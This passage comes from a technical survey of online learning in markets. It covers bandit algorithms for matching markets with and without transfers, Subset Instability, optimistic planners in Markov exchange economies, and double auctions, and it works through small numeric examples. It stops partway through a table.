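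This is the argument for UCB1 with matchings in place of arms. The feedback also corrects the estimate that led to the worse pairing. After each round, the planner observes how much Ben and Dan gained from their match, and once its estimate for them falls below 0.5, it switches to the better pairing.

### Subset Instability

Jagadeesan, Wei and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learning Equilibria in Matching Markets from Bandit Feedback* that the total value of the matches is too weak a measure for a market with transfers. Suppose a ride is worth 2 to a passenger and costs the driver 1. Matching them is efficient at any fare, but only a fare between 1 and 2 is stable. At a fare of 5, total value is still 1, but the passenger loses 3 and would leave the platform.

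Jagadeesan and colleagues propose a measure called Subset Instability. It is the largest difference, over all groups of agents, between the highest total value a group could create by matching only among themselves and the group's current total net utility. With the fare of 5, it is 3, because the passenger would gain 3 by staying unmatched. Subset Instability is zero exactly when the outcome is stable, and it is never smaller than the loss in welfare.

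In the freelance example, suppose Dan's work costs him 0.3 and is worth 0.4 to Ben, but the planner's upper estimate of that value is 0.9. In one solution that is stable under the upper estimates, Ben pays Dan 0.55 and so loses 0.15. If the planner overestimated Ana's and Cara's values for their match by 0.05 each, Cara's net utility is 0.35. Ben and Cara together get 0.2 but could create 0.6 if matched with each other. Subset Instability is therefore 0.4, twice the welfare loss.

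The measure also equals the smallest total subsidy that would make the outcome stable, here 0.4 for Ben and Cara. Jagadeesan and colleagues interpret this subsidy as the planner's cost of learning, the amount the planner would have to pay to keep agents from leaving for a competitor who already knows everyone's values. The subsidy formulation makes the measure easy to compute because, although the number of groups doubles with every additional agent, a linear program for the subsidies needs only one constraint for each possible pair and two for each agent.

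Subset Instability differs from the welfare loss only because of the transfers. Martinez, Garrido-Lucero and Grandi (2025), in *Stability in Online Assignment Games*, prove that for every matching, some transfers make the two equal. If Ben paid 0.3 instead of 0.55, Subset Instability would fall to 0.2. But finding such transfers requires the true values. Martinez and colleagues study markets where values are known but buyers arrive one at a time, so the planner may have to set a price before it knows who will come next. Splitting each pair's value equally then keeps the outcome reasonably stable. If the matching achieves a share λ of the maximum welfare, Subset Instability is at most 1 − λ/2 of that maximum.

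### Regret of optimistic matching

Jagadeesan and colleagues' MatchUCB algorithm keeps an upper confidence bound on each agent's utility from each possible partner. In every round, it solves the two linear programs as if these bounds were the true utilities, then carries out the resulting matching and transfers.

Subset Instability is then at most the sum of the widths of the confidence intervals for the chosen matches. The outcome is stable under the upper estimates, so no group could gain by leaving if those estimates were correct. A group's true total utility from matching on its own is no higher than the planner estimated. Its true utility under the planner's matching can be lower than estimated, but only by the overestimates for its members' current matches. No group can therefore gain more than the sum of those overestimates. In the example, Ben and Cara can gain 0.4, and the overestimates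 add up to 0.6.

The rest of the proof adds up the widths, as in a bandit proof. The next table gives the regret, measured by Subset Instability and up to logarithmic factors, when at most n of the N agents take part in each round. The last column is for 100 agents who all take part in every round, with five types or five features.

| What the planner knows about preferences | Regret | Example |
|---|---|---|
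| Nothing | N√(nT) | 1,000√T |
| Each agent's type, out of c types that determine utilities | c√(nT) | 50√T |
| d features of each agent, on which others' utilities depend linearly | d√(NnT) | 500√T |

If there is no structure and all agents take part in every round, no algorithm can improve on the first bound by more than logarithmic factors. Structure therefore matters a lot in a large market, but with 100 agents, linear features help only if there are fewer than ten features.

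Learning can also be slow in practice. With 50 agents on each side, a million rounds and the published constants, the upper bound for a utility that averages zero stays at its cap until the planner has matched the two agents nearly 1,200 times. If the planner tried all pairs equally often, reaching that count would take about 59,000 rounds.

The planner's regret grows like √T, while regret for VCG prices grows like T^(2/3), even though transfers and VCG prices both depend on matches that the planner doesn't choose. The rates differ because stability allows a range of prices and VCG requires an exact one. If Ana values an item at 0.9 and Ben values it at 0.6, the VCG price is 0.6, but any price from 0.6 to 0.9 is stable. A planner whose upper estimate of Ben's value is 0.7 can charge Ana 0.7 without learning his value more precisely. If its upper estimate were higher for Ben than for Ana,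 it would give him the item and learn from the result.

Some stable solutions are safer than others. If the planner slightly overestimates the ride's value at 2.01 and sets the fare at that amount, the passenger loses 0.01, and a more accurate estimate reduces this loss without removing it. Jagadeesan and colleagues therefore also give a version that sets transfers with some slack on all sides. Its regret on a fixed problem is of order N⁵·ln(NT)/Δ², where Δ is the difference in total value between the best and second-best matchings. In the example with four agents, Δ is 0.2, and this bound falls below the √T bound only after about 10 million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms.

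The planner may even make a profit. Suppose an agent has to give up ε in time or fees to find a different partner. The planner can then charge each agent up to about ε per round without losing her, and it spends some of this money on subsidies while its estimates are poor. If the same N agents take part in every round, the planner starts to make a profit after about N/ε² rounds, up to constants and logarithms. For 100 agents and ε = 0.1, N/ε² is 10,000.

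### Matching without transfers

In dating or college admissions, money usually can't make up for an unwanted partner. Stable matchings then needn't maximise total value, so the linear program no longer applies. The planner can instead use the Gale–Shapley algorithm, in which agents on one side make offers in order of preference and those on the other side keep the best offer so far. Jagadeesan and colleagues run it on upper confidence bounds and again measure instability by the subsidies that would stabilise the matching. Regret is of order N^(3/2)·√T, up to logarithms, the same as with transfers when all agents take part in every round.

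Athanasopoulos and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Learning in Matching Games with Bandit Feedback*, extend this measure to partners whose utilities depend on what they do after they are matched. Each pair plays a zero-sum game, in which one agent's gain is the other's loss, and the payoffs are unknown at first. An agent estimates each game optimistically, ranks possible partners by the value of their games, and plays the strategy with the best guaranteed result under her estimates. She also sees her partner's action. If the two sides have p and a agents, with m and k actions each, the stated regret is of order √(T·m·k·p·a), up to logarithms. If everyone has one action, this is ordinary matching without transfers, and the bound is smaller than Jagadeesan and colleagues' bound by a factor of about √N. Athanasopoulos and Dimitrakakis say the two bounds agree, so a factor may be missing from the stated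 rate.

### Markets with changing conditions

A ride-hailing company also influences its future market, for example by changing prices or sending drivers to another part of town. *Learn to Match with No Regret* (Min, Wang and colleagues, 2022) models this as an MDP called a Markov matching market. The state includes a context, such as the time of day and where the cars are. At each of H steps, the planner takes an action, matches the agents who are present and sets transfers. The context and the action determine the agents' utilities and the probabilities of the next context. The planner aims to maximize total welfare over an episode, but must keep the matching stable at every step.

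Suppose an episode has two steps. If the planner leaves drivers where they are, the best matching is worth 1.1 now and 0.5 later. If it sends some of them to the airport, the best matching is worth 0.9 now and 1.4 later. Sending them is better because the total is 2.3 rather than 1.6. A planner that leaves the drivers in place and chooses a matching worth 0.9 at the first step gets a total of 1.4, so its regret is 0.9. Of this, 0.7 comes from the wrong action and 0.2 from the wrong matching.

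To learn which action is best, the planner needs to know the value of the best matching in each context. But it only sees noisy utilities from the matching it chose, which may not be the best one, so it has no unbiased estimate of the reward it needs for planning. Min and colleagues replace this reward with the highest total value of any matching under the upper estimates. In the freelance example, this surrogate reward is 1.5. It is at least as high as the true reward of 1.1, and the excess of 0.4 can't be larger than the overestimates of 0.6 on the chosen pairs. The same overestimates therefore limit both the planning error and the instability of the matching.

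### Sequential Optimistic Matching

Min and colleagues call their algorithm Sequential Optimistic Matching. Any optimistic method for MDPs can do the planning, but they analyse a version based on LSVI-UCB. Each context-action pair has d known features, as does each pair of agents. Utilities are linear in the d² products of these features, and transition probabilities are linear in the context-action features.

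Before each episode, the planner works backwards from step H. At each step, it does the following:

1. It estimates the agents' utilities by ridge regression on past feedback, adds an elliptical bonus, and cuts off the result at −1 and 1.
2. For a given context and action, it finds the matching with the highest total upper estimate. That total is the surrogate reward.
3. It estimates the expected value of the next context by a second ridge regression and adds another bonus. The Q-value is the sum of this and the surrogate reward, up to a cap.

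At each step of the episode, the planner takes the action with the highest Q-value. It then solves the two linear programs using the upper estimates for the current context and action, carries out the matching and transfers, and records the utilities the matched agents report.

The backward pass takes a lot of computation because the second regression needs the value of every next context seen so far. After 1,000 episodes of 10 steps, a planner with 10 possible actions must solve about 90,000 matching problems before the next episode, unless it can reuse earlier results.

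### The planner's regret and the agents' regret

Min and colleagues split the regret in the same way as in the example with the airport. The planner's regret is what its actions would lose if every matching were the best one for its context. The agents' regret is the total Subset Instability of the matchings, which is at least as large as the welfare lost through poor matchings. Total regret is therefore at most the sum of the two. Over K episodes, the bounds are as follows, up to logarithmic factors:

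- The agents' regret is of order d²·(M_1 + … + M_H)·√K, where M_h is the number of agents on the smaller side of the market at step h.
- The planner's regret is of order d^(5/2)·H·(W_1 + … + W_H)·√K, where W_h is an upper limit on the value of any matching at step h.

Neither bound depends on the number of contexts. If M and W are the same at every step, the agents' regret grows in proportion to H and the planner's in proportion to H². The planner's regret depends on the size of the market only through W_h, which can be much smaller than M_h if few of the possible matches are worth making.

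The corresponding bound for LSVI-UCB has d^(3/2) instead of d^(5/2). The additional factor of d probably comes from the surrogate reward, because the planner's value functions also depend on the d² × d² matrix used to compute the utility bonuses. The agents' bound may be larger than necessary. All pairs share the same unknown weights, so a step with M matches also gives the planner M observations, and accounting for them more carefully should replace M with about √M.

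In the ride-hailing application that Min and colleagues describe, an episode is one day. With d = H = 10, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the agents' bound improves on the trivial bound after about d⁴ days, or 27 years, and the planner's bound does so after about d⁵H² days, or 27,000 years. The algorithm may learn much faster than these bounds guarantee, but Min and colleagues report no experiments that test this.

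### When matches change the future

The model assumes that only the planner's action, not the matching, affects the next context. This is hard to accept for ride-hailing, since every trip moves a car. The assumption also lets the planner pursue welfare and stability together. At a single step, the two never conflict, because a stable matching has the highest total value. But suppose that matching Ana with Dan and Ben with Cara ties up a freelancer into the next day, when the best matching is then worth 0.5 instead of 1. The total over two days is 1.6, compared with 1.9 for the other pairing, so maximizing welfare requires a matching that is unstable on the first day.

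Agents in Min and colleagues' model are myopic and judge every match by its immediate result. Agents who expected better matches or payments later might accept the other pairing. Economists have definitions of stability for agents who look ahead, but how to learn matchings that meet those definitions is an open problem. In the model, the same agents also arrive at the same steps in every episode. Min and colleagues say the context could include who is present, but the planner would then also have to learn how participation changes.

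Agents could also gain by misreporting. If the passenger claimed that the ride was worth 1.2 instead of 2, a planner who believed this would charge at most 1.2. Jagadeesan and colleagues explicitly leave such manipulation aside. Min and colleagues call their agents strategic but assume that the planner observes true utilities plus independent noise.

*Learn to Match* (Zong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents Learn2Match, a simulated labour market in which matches affect later outcomes. Workers and firms interview each other, form matches and can end them. With the main settings, each side initially gets about half of what its partner can eventually offer, apart from noise, and about 95% after three periods. Anyone who changes partners therefore starts again at about half of what the new partner can offer, and the first results of a match are a poor guide to its long-run value.

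The market has no central planner. In one version, each agent trains its own policy with PPO, a standard deep reinforcement learning method. In the other, the agents follow a coordinated explore-then-commit schedule. PPO achieved higher welfare and lower regret with both 5 and 20 agents on each side. However, PPO agents interviewed few partners and then stayed with promising ones, so they learned less about who would suit them best. PPO also had the advantage of training on many simulated markets beforehand, while explore-then-commit had to use part of each run to try out partners. Zong and colleagues didn't test an optimistic algorithm, so it is unclear how well optimism would work in such a market.

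## Exchange economies that change over time

In Guo and colleagues' model, the exchange economy is the same in every round. But in a real computing cluster, the resources each team owns change whenever the manager buys or reassigns machines. Liu and colleagues study a planner who steers such changes while learning what the agents want. Their algorithm is optimistic, which is surprising because upper confidence bounds failed in Guo and colleagues' simpler economy.

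### The Markov exchange economy

An episode has H steps, with N agents and one planner. The state at each step consists of a context, such as the day's workload, and the agents' endowments. The agents trade until they reach a competitive equilibrium for that step alone, since each cares only about her current utility. The planner takes an action that sets the probabilities of the next state but has no effect on current trades. It then observes every agent's utility from her bundle. The planner aims to maximise the agents' total utility over the episode.

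Suppose again that Ana owns one unit of memory and Ben one unit of processors. She spends half her budget on each good, and he spends a quarter of his on memory. Their total utility in equilibrium is 1.03. The planner can order one more unit for tomorrow, either memory for Ana or processors for Ben.

| Tomorrow's equilibrium | Extra memory for Ana | Extra processors for Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Price of processors, if memory costs 1 | 4 | 1 |
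| Ana's bundle | (1, 0.25) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Ben's bundle | (1, 0.75) | (0.5, 1.5) |
| Total utility | 1.31 | 1.64 |

The planner should order processors. But if it estimated that Ben spent half his budget on memory, it would predict a total of 1.41 for either order and have no basis for choosing between them. A mistake about preferences can therefore lead to bad planning as well as bad trades.

A planner who knew everything could solve the problem in two stages. The equilibrium in a given state doesn't depend on the planner's policy, so they could first compute the equilibrium for every state. The planner could then treat the total utility in that equilibrium as the state's reward and find the best actions by dynamic programming.

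This works because trades don't affect the next state, an assumption that Min and colleagues also make for matching markets. The assumption suits processing time, which is lost if unused, but it rules out saving and investment.

### Measuring both kinds of mistake

Total utility alone can't measure the planner's regret, because an exchange equilibrium doesn't generally maximise total utility. Suppose every bundle were worth ten times as much to Ana. Her demand and the equilibrium would stay the same, and total utility at the equilibrium would be 4.2. If the planner instead gave each agent half of each good, total utility would be 5.5. The planner would have done better than the equilibrium by that measure, although at equal prices Ben would rather buy less memory and more processors.

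Liu and colleagues therefore define a joint measure of suboptimality, SubOpt(π, ν). In each state, the planner's policy π gives its action, and the agents' policy ν gives everyone's bundle and the prices. SubOpt combines two sets of fixed-point equations, one describing when the trades form an equilibrium and the other describing when the planner's actions maximise welfare. When a pair of policies minimises SubOpt, the agents are in equilibrium at every step, and the planner gets the highest welfare possible given that they trade this way. Regret is the sum of SubOpt over K episodes.

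### The MOLM algorithm

The online algorithm is called MOLM, for model-based optimistic online learning. Before each episode, the planner does the following:

1. It uses the data from earlier episodes to build a confidence set of utility functions and a confidence set of transition models. For the transitions, it uses value-targeted regression.
2. It picks optimistic utility functions from the first set and computes the competitive equilibrium that they imply in each state. This gives the prices and the bundles.
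3. It picks an optimistic transition model from the second set and chooses the action with the highest expected total value in the next state.

The regret is of order

H²N√(dK),

up to logarithmic factors, where d is the eluder dimension of the function classes. If every utility lies between 0 and 1, the bound becomes informative after about H²d episodes, or 1,000 episodes for H = d = 10, ignoring constants and logarithms.

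That figure is probably too low, because the usual bound also depends on the size of the function class, which adds another √d for linear functions. The rate is then N times that of UCRL-VTR, and the threshold rises to 10,000 episodes.

### Why optimism is difficult here

The results of Guo and colleagues and of Liu and colleagues seem to conflict. To see whether they do, recall the chain of inequalities for a single agent, with û for the planner's estimate of her true utility u:

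u(x*) ≤ û(x*) ≤ û(x_t) ≤ u(x_t) + error.

The first inequality requires an estimate that isn't too low at x*, the best bundle she can afford. The second requires x_t, the bundle she receives, to be her demand under the estimated utility, so the estimated economy must have an equilibrium. The third is useful only if the error shrinks at the bundles she receives. The two methods that Guo and colleagues rejected each meet only two of these requirements for their class of utilities.

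| Estimate | High enough at x* | Equilibrium exists | Error shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated utility plus a bonus | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| Every weight at its upper bound | Yes | Yes | Not always |
| One function from the confidence set | Depends on the function | Yes, if it does for the whole class | Yes |

For example, suppose an agent's utility is w₁ times her memory plus w₂ times her processors. Both true weights are 1, and she has always received half a unit of each good. Her reports show that the weights add up to 2, but each could be anything from 0.5 to 1.5. With both weights at their upper limit of 1.5, the planner predicts a utility of 1.5 for a bundle that she has always reported to be worth 1. Further reports about the same bundle don't reduce the error.

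MOLM avoids this because it uses a function from the confidence set, which has to fit the data. Weights of 1.5 and 0.5 are possible, and they correctly predict a utility of 1 for the usual bundle. But they overestimate the utility of bundles with more memory than processors and underestimate the utility of bundles with more processors than memory. Whether the estimate is optimistic therefore depends on which bundle is x*.

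The result therefore depends on which function the planner picks. It could pick the one that predicts the highest total utility in equilibrium. If the true utilities are in the confidence set, this prediction is at least as high as the true equilibrium total, and the planner needs such an upper bound to choose its actions. Picking this function also helps in the static example where the planner got stuck. If Ben's share for memory could be anything from 0.25 to 0.5, the predicted total is highest at 0.25, which is the correct share.

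The same rule fails if Ana's utilities are ten times as large. The predicted total is then 4.2 for a share of 0.25 and 5.5 for a share of 0.5, so the planner chooses 0.5 and gives each agent half of each good. As before, it keeps choosing the same allocation, so the equilibrium loss is again 0.07 in every round, even though welfare is higher than in equilibrium.

Estimates that are too high for every bundle would protect the agents, but they could mislead the planner. If the planner overestimates how much Ben gains from processors, it predicts a higher price for them and a smaller share for Ana, so the predicted total value can be lower than the true one. Matching markets with transfers don't have this problem, because their equilibrium maximises total value.

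These examples, which are not from Liu and colleagues, limit how widely the √K bound can apply. It can't hold for every family of utilities and every way of choosing an optimistic function if the loss measure is as strict as the equilibrium loss of Guo and colleagues. Optimism clearly works, for example, when the planner knows each agent's utility function except for its scale. The scale doesn't affect demand, so the planner can compute the equilibrium from the start, and the largest plausible scales give an upper bound on welfare. But the planner then has nothing left to learn about how agents trade. The √K bound is best understood as a result for particular classes of utilities, not as evidence that optimism works in exchange economies generally.

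It also measures the amount of data needed, not the computing time. Searching a confidence set for the most favourable function can be intractable, as with ELEANOR, and the planner must also compute an equilibrium for each candidate it considers. Fast algorithms for this exist in special cases such as linear utilities, but probably not for exchange economies in general.

### Learning from existing records

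Liu and colleagues also give a pessimistic version, MPLM, for a planner with K recorded episodes and no chance to experiment. It computes the equilibrium from pessimistic utility estimates. It then evaluates each of its own policies under the least favourable transition model in the confidence set, and chooses the policy with the highest welfare in that worst case. The resulting policies have a SubOpt of order

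H²N√(C*ι/K),

up to logarithms. Here ι measures the size of the function classes, and C* measures how well the records cover the jointly optimal policies. For example, if these policies lead to a certain state and trade in half of all episodes, but only 5% of the recorded episodes contain them, C* is at least 10. The records don't have to cover any other policies.

With H = 10 and C*ι = 100, reducing the loss to 0.1 per agent and step takes about a million recorded episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

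This coverage condition is weaker than the one for VCG prices, which also requires records that cover, for each agent, the policy that would be best if that agent were absent. But it raises a similar question to the online bound, because the bundle an agent would most like to buy depends on the prices the planner sets from its estimates. Records of trades at the true equilibrium prices may contain little information about what the agent would want at somewhat different prices, unless the class of utilities lets the planner infer this from the records.

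### Households that save

Other researchers use reinforcement learning without optimistic exploration to compute the equilibrium of an economic model. Their models can include agents who look ahead, unlike the model of Liu and colleagues. *Finding Regularized Competitive Equilibria of Heterogeneous Agent Macroeconomic Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Min and colleagues, 2023) generalises the Aiyagari model, a standard model of saving from 1994.

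The economy has infinitely many households. Each has some capital and a randomly changing income, and decides how much to save for the next step. No household can influence wages or the return on capital by itself, but together their savings determine how much capital firms can use. In equilibrium, households save optimally given the wage and return, and their combined savings lead profit-maximising firms to set that same wage and return.

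For the current wage and return, the ConcaveHAM algorithm estimates the households' Q-function from recorded data by repeated regression and derives a savings policy from it. It then computes the wage and return that would result from this policy and repeats both steps with the new values. The regressions use only concave functions, because each additional unit of savings is worth less than the one before. Using concave functions removes the need to divide capital and savings into a grid, whose size would grow exponentially with the number of variables.

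Households in this model also choose somewhat randomly, but better choices are more likely. Without the randomness, a tiny error in the Q-function could cause a large jump in savings, and there might be several equilibria. The algorithm therefore finds a "regularized" equilibrium, which differs somewhat from one with perfectly rational households.

Xu and colleagues prove convergence when each iteration multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by at most some κ below 1. If κ is 0.8, less than 4% of the initial distance remains after 15 iterations. With M data points, the remaining error is of order M^(−2/(d+2)) for general concave functions and M^(−4/(d+4)) for piecewise-linear ones, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of variables that describe a household and its choice. For d = 3, reducing the error to a tenth takes about 316 times as much data in the first case and 56 times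 as much in the second.

The theorem assumes that exploration has already happened. For every wage and return, there must be a data set in which each combination of state and savings occurs at least 1/D times as often as it would under any policy. The proof also requires γD to be below 1, where γ is the weight a household gives to the next step relative to the current one. If two policies never choose the same savings, D is at least 2, so γ must be below one half. Most macroeconomic models assume much more patient households.

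The method may still work in cases the proof does not cover. In a simulation where households could be employed or unemployed, the wage and return converged within 15 iterations, and the errors across 50 runs fell at about the predicted rate as the amount of data grew. The data came from households that saved random amounts, so the data covered the possible choices well.

### Far-sighted traders

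*Infinite Horizon Markov Economies* (Goktas, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) returns to exchange economies with a finite number of consumers, but here the consumers plan ahead. In each period, they buy goods and assets. An asset pays out goods in the next period, in amounts that depend on the state of the world. For example, Ana could buy an asset that delivers processors if her own supply fails. The market may be incomplete, meaning that there are too few assets to insure against every risk.

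The solution concept is a recursive Radner equilibrium, in which prices and choices depend only on the current state. Every consumer maximises her expected discounted utility over all the plans she can afford, and total demand for goods and assets doesn't exceed supply. Goktas and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium exists under standard conditions, such as convexity. Earlier proofs covered only economies with one consumer, one good or one asset.

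The proof turns the economy into a game with an additional player, an auctioneer who sets the prices. The auctioneer's reward is the value of excess demand at those prices, so the auctioneer gains by raising the price of any good for which demand exceeds supply. When no player can gain by changing their policy, the economy is in equilibrium.

Exploitability is the total amount that the players could gain by changing their policies one at a time. It is zero in equilibrium, so an algorithm can search for an equilibrium by reducing exploitability step by step. But exploitability can have flat regions and local minima where it isn't zero. Goktas and colleagues prove only that their algorithm gets close, in polynomial time, to a point where small changes bring almost no improvement. Every equilibrium meets this condition, but other points may meet it too, and Goktas and colleagues call the result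 "arguably a relatively weak theoretical conclusion". A stronger guarantee is unlikely because finding an equilibrium is computationally hard in general.

In the experiments, GAPNet used one neural network to propose prices and trades and another to look for profitable deviations. The method requires a simulator that shows how rewards and transition probabilities respond to small changes. The main test economies had 10 consumers, 10 goods, one asset and five states of the world. Goktas and colleagues compared GAPNet with the neural projection method, which macroeconomists use to minimise violations of the equilibrium conditions directly. When transitions were deterministic, neural projection did well on the measures it was designed to minimise. When transitions were random, it did worse, while GAPNet achieved low values for exploitability, violations of the equilibrium conditions and errors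 in the Bellman equations.

The consumers' behaviour was also plausible. With linear utilities, they spent 97–98% of their wealth on current consumption and bought almost no assets. With Cobb–Douglas utilities, which reward steady consumption, they spent 88–90% and invested the rest, and more patient consumers invested more. Training was less stable in larger economies with 20 consumers, 20 goods and five assets, but exploitability still fell to near zero. These results are better than the theorem guarantees, although measured exploitability may be too low if the second network fails to find a profitable deviation.

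### How common regret guarantees are

Neither ConcaveHAM nor GAPNet has a regret bound, which seems typical of economic applications beyond bandits. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) lists among the main weaknesses of reinforcement learning its lack of global convergence guarantees outside tabular settings, its need for large amounts of data, and its sensitivity to tuning. The point about convergence is fair for deep networks but too broad if it includes linear MDPs, for which LSVI-UCB has a proven regret bound. Rawat discusses regret bounds mainly for bandit problems, where knowledge of the economic structure can improve them.

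Part of the reason is that reinforcement learning researchers usually work with simulators, as Rawat points out. They can easily generate millions of trials, so they care more about computing time than about rewards lost during learning. The same is true of an economist looking for a model's equilibrium. But the planner of Liu and colleagues learns from real trades, so its mistakes leave the agents worse off.

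## Markets in which the traders themselves learn

In the previous sections, a seller or planner collected everyone's feedback and decided what to try next. On a freelance platform or an exchange, the participants may keep their estimates to themselves and choose for their own benefit. What each can learn then depends on what the others do. A client finds out how good a freelancer is only if he accepts her job, and a buyer finds out what a good is worth to her only if somebody sells it to her. So a participant can overestimate an option and never be able to correct the mistake.

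### Clients who compete for the same freelancers

*Competing Bandits in Matching Markets* (Liu, Mania and Jordan, 2019) considers a market without transfers. In freelance terms, N clients don't know how well each of K freelancers will work for them, while the freelancers know which clients they prefer. In every round, each client sends the platform a ranking of the freelancers. The platform runs the Gale–Shapley algorithm, with the clients making the offers, and each client then sees a noisy measure of how well her own match worked.

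A matching is stable if no client and freelancer would both prefer each other to their current partners. There may be several stable matchings, and if all rankings are correct, the Gale–Shapley algorithm gives every client the best partner she has in any stable matching. Liu, Mania and Jordan therefore measure a client's regret in two ways, against her best stable partner and against her worst.

Suppose clients rank freelancers by upper confidence bounds. If the resulting matching is unstable, some client has overestimated the freelancer she is matched with, and seeing his work corrects her estimate. Living in an overrated house has the same effect in Lin's housing markets. Regret against the worst stable partner is therefore at most of order NK ln T/Δ², where Δ is the smallest difference between any client's values for two freelancers.

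This argument doesn't help if the matching is stable but bad for the clients. Liu, Mania and Jordan give an example with three clients and three freelancers, whose preferences are listed here from most to least preferred.

| Client | True preferences | Freelancer | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Cara, Dan, Finn | Cara | Ben, Eve, Ana |
| Ben | Dan, Cara, Finn | Dan | Ana, Ben, Eve |
| Eve | Finn, Cara, Dan | Finn | Eve, Ana, Ben |

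All three clients could have their first choice. But suppose Eve has rarely worked with Cara, so her upper bound for Cara is higher than for Finn. Eve makes Cara an offer, and Cara drops Ana for Eve. Ana goes to Dan, who drops Ben for Ana. Ben goes to Cara, who drops Eve for Ben, and Eve ends up with Finn.

Eve has her true favourite and loses nothing. But she didn't work with Cara, so her upper bound for Cara doesn't fall, and the same offers and rejections follow in the next round. Ana and Ben keep getting their second choices. If a first choice is worth 0.8 and a second choice 0.6, each of them loses 200,000 over a million rounds. This matching is also stable, because Cara prefers Ben to Ana and Dan prefers Ana to Ben, so their regret against the worst stable partner is zero.

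In a standard bandit problem, the learner always gets the arm with the highest index. In a matching market, a client can rank a freelancer first and still not be matched with him, so she learns nothing new about him. Kong and Li (2023) write in *Player-optimal Stable Regret for Bandit Learning in Matching Markets* that an upper bound "does not guarantee exploration". A client may also have no reason of her own to find out more about a particular freelancer.

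### Exploring on a schedule

Explore-then-commit avoids this problem. The platform first rotates the freelancers until every client has worked with each of them h times, then runs the Gale–Shapley algorithm once, ranking by average result. Liu, Mania and Jordan prove that, with a suitable h, regret against the best stable partner is of order K ln T/Δ². If a third choice is worth 0.4 in the example, their formula for a million rounds gives about 3,100 rounds of exploration and a regret of at most about 740 for Ana. However, the platform needs T and Δ to choose h, and it is unlikely to know Δ.

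A small Δ also does more harm here than in a bandit. Suppose Cara and Dan both prefer Ana to Ben, and Ana's values for them differ by only 0.001. If Ana chooses wrongly for a million rounds, she loses 1,000. But Ben gets whoever is left, and if his values differ by 0.5, he can lose 500,000 because of Ana's mistake. So explore-then-commit no longer has the T^(2/3) guarantee that it has in a bandit regardless of the size of the gaps.

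Later algorithms also need no platform. In *Bandit Learning in Decentralized Matching Markets* by Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2020), clients see who worked for whom in the previous round. Each client rules out any freelancer who worked in that round for someone the freelancer prefers to her, then makes an offer to the remaining freelancer with the highest upper bound. With a small probability she repeats her last offer instead, because otherwise two clients could collide forever. Regret against the worst stable partner is of order ln T if all freelancers rank the clients alike, and (ln T)² in general.

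With five clients and a repeat probability of 0.1, the constant in the general bound exceeds 10^2,500. In simulations with the same repeat probability and 5 to 20 clients, average regret fell substantially within 5,000 rounds, so the bound is a poor guide to how the algorithm performs.

Kong and Li return to scheduled exploration. The clients first obtain different numbers by all making offers to the same freelancer, who accepts one per round. They then use these numbers to rotate through the freelancers without colliding. After each block of exploration, there is a round in which a client makes an offer only if her confidence intervals separate her top N choices. Once everyone sees N matches in such a round, all clients start the Gale–Shapley algorithm. Regret against the best stable partner is of order K ln T/Δ², and the clients don't need to know Δ. According to *Optimal Analysis for Bandit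 Learning in Matching Markets with Serial Dictatorship* (2025), the known lower bound is of order N ln T/Δ² + K ln T/Δ, so Kong and Li's rate is the best possible when there are as many clients as freelancers.

Explore-then-commit also works when the freelancers have to learn their preferences. *Explore-then-Commit Algorithms for Decentralized Two-Sided Matching Markets* (2024) proves logarithmic regret for this case, with 32K ln T/Δ² rounds of exploration.

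### Learning from interviews

*Two-Sided Time-Independent Regret for Matching Markets with Limited Interviews* (Mirfakhar, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies markets in which participants can also learn about partners they aren't matched with. In each round, a worker interviews with two firms and then applies to one of them. Each interview gives both sides a noisy impression of each other. In the earlier example, Eve could interview Cara and still hire Finn.

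Regret then has an upper bound that doesn't depend on T, even if the firms are also learning. Workers can keep exploring without giving up a good match, so the probability of a wrong ranking falls fast enough for the total loss to stay finite. Plain averages are enough for this result, without optimism. It assumes interviews are free, which is reasonable for viewing a profile but less so for a trial task.

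Firms may also leave a position vacant for a round. Suppose a firm hires the wrong worker because of early errors and later learns that it prefers another. The preferred worker cannot know this and may never apply again. If the firm rejects its current worker, workers can see the vacancy, and they start to move until they reach a stable matching.

### Double auctions

Basu and Sankararaman (2023), in *Double Auctions with Two-sided Bandit Feedback*, study traders who must learn their own valuations, which lie on a continuous scale. N buyers and M sellers trade identical goods, at most one unit each per round. A buyer's valuation is what a unit is worth to her, and a seller's is what she gives up by selling one. Traders get a noisy observation of their valuation only when they trade.

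The auctioneer uses the average-price rule. It sorts the buyers' bids from highest to lowest and the sellers' asks from lowest to highest, and pairs them in that order as long as the bid is at least as high as the ask. These pairs all trade at one price, halfway between the lowest bid and the highest ask among them. If the buyers' valuations are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, the sellers' are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and all bid truthfully, two pairs trade at a price of 0.6. The total gain from trade is 1.6 − 0.7 = 0.9, the highest possible, and the auctioneer neither makes nor loses money.

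### How optimism on both sides stops trade

Suppose a market has one buyer, who values the good at 0.7, and one seller, who values it at 0.5. In their first trade, noise makes the good seem worth 0.4 to the buyer and 0.8 to the seller. If both then quote their upper confidence bounds, they add the same bonus to their estimates, because they have traded equally often. The bid is therefore 0.4 below the ask, and they don't trade. Without a trade they learn nothing, so their estimates don't change. The bonuses grow over time, but they grow equally, so the gap stays at 0.4.

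The bonuses cancel, and the market fails as greedy choice does in a bandit. With standard normal noise, the buyer's estimate is below the seller's after the first trade with probability 44%. If that happens, the two lose a gain of 0.2 in every later round.

Basu and Sankararaman's remedy is for buyers to bid their upper confidence bounds and sellers to ask their lower ones. The bonus in round t, after n trades, is √(α ln t / n). With α = 4, it is about 1.67 in the second round, which is more than the gap of 0.4, so the pair trades again. More generally, with high probability, buyers bid at least their valuations and sellers ask at most theirs, so there are at least as many trades as there should be.

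This rule is optimistic about the gain from trade, although Basu and Sankararaman contrast it with optimism. A seller's profit is the price minus her valuation, so a low estimate of her valuation gives a high estimate of her profit. If she used an upper bound on her valuation instead, she would be optimistic only about the good itself, which would give her a reason not to sell it.

### A round with six traders

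Suppose the six traders from the first example have reached round 10,000. Their averages happen to be exactly right, and α is 4.

| Trader | Valuation | Trades so far | Bonus | Bid or ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer 1 | 0.9 | 10,000 | 0.06 | 0.96 |
| Buyer 2 | 0.7 | 10,000 | 0.06 | 0.76 |
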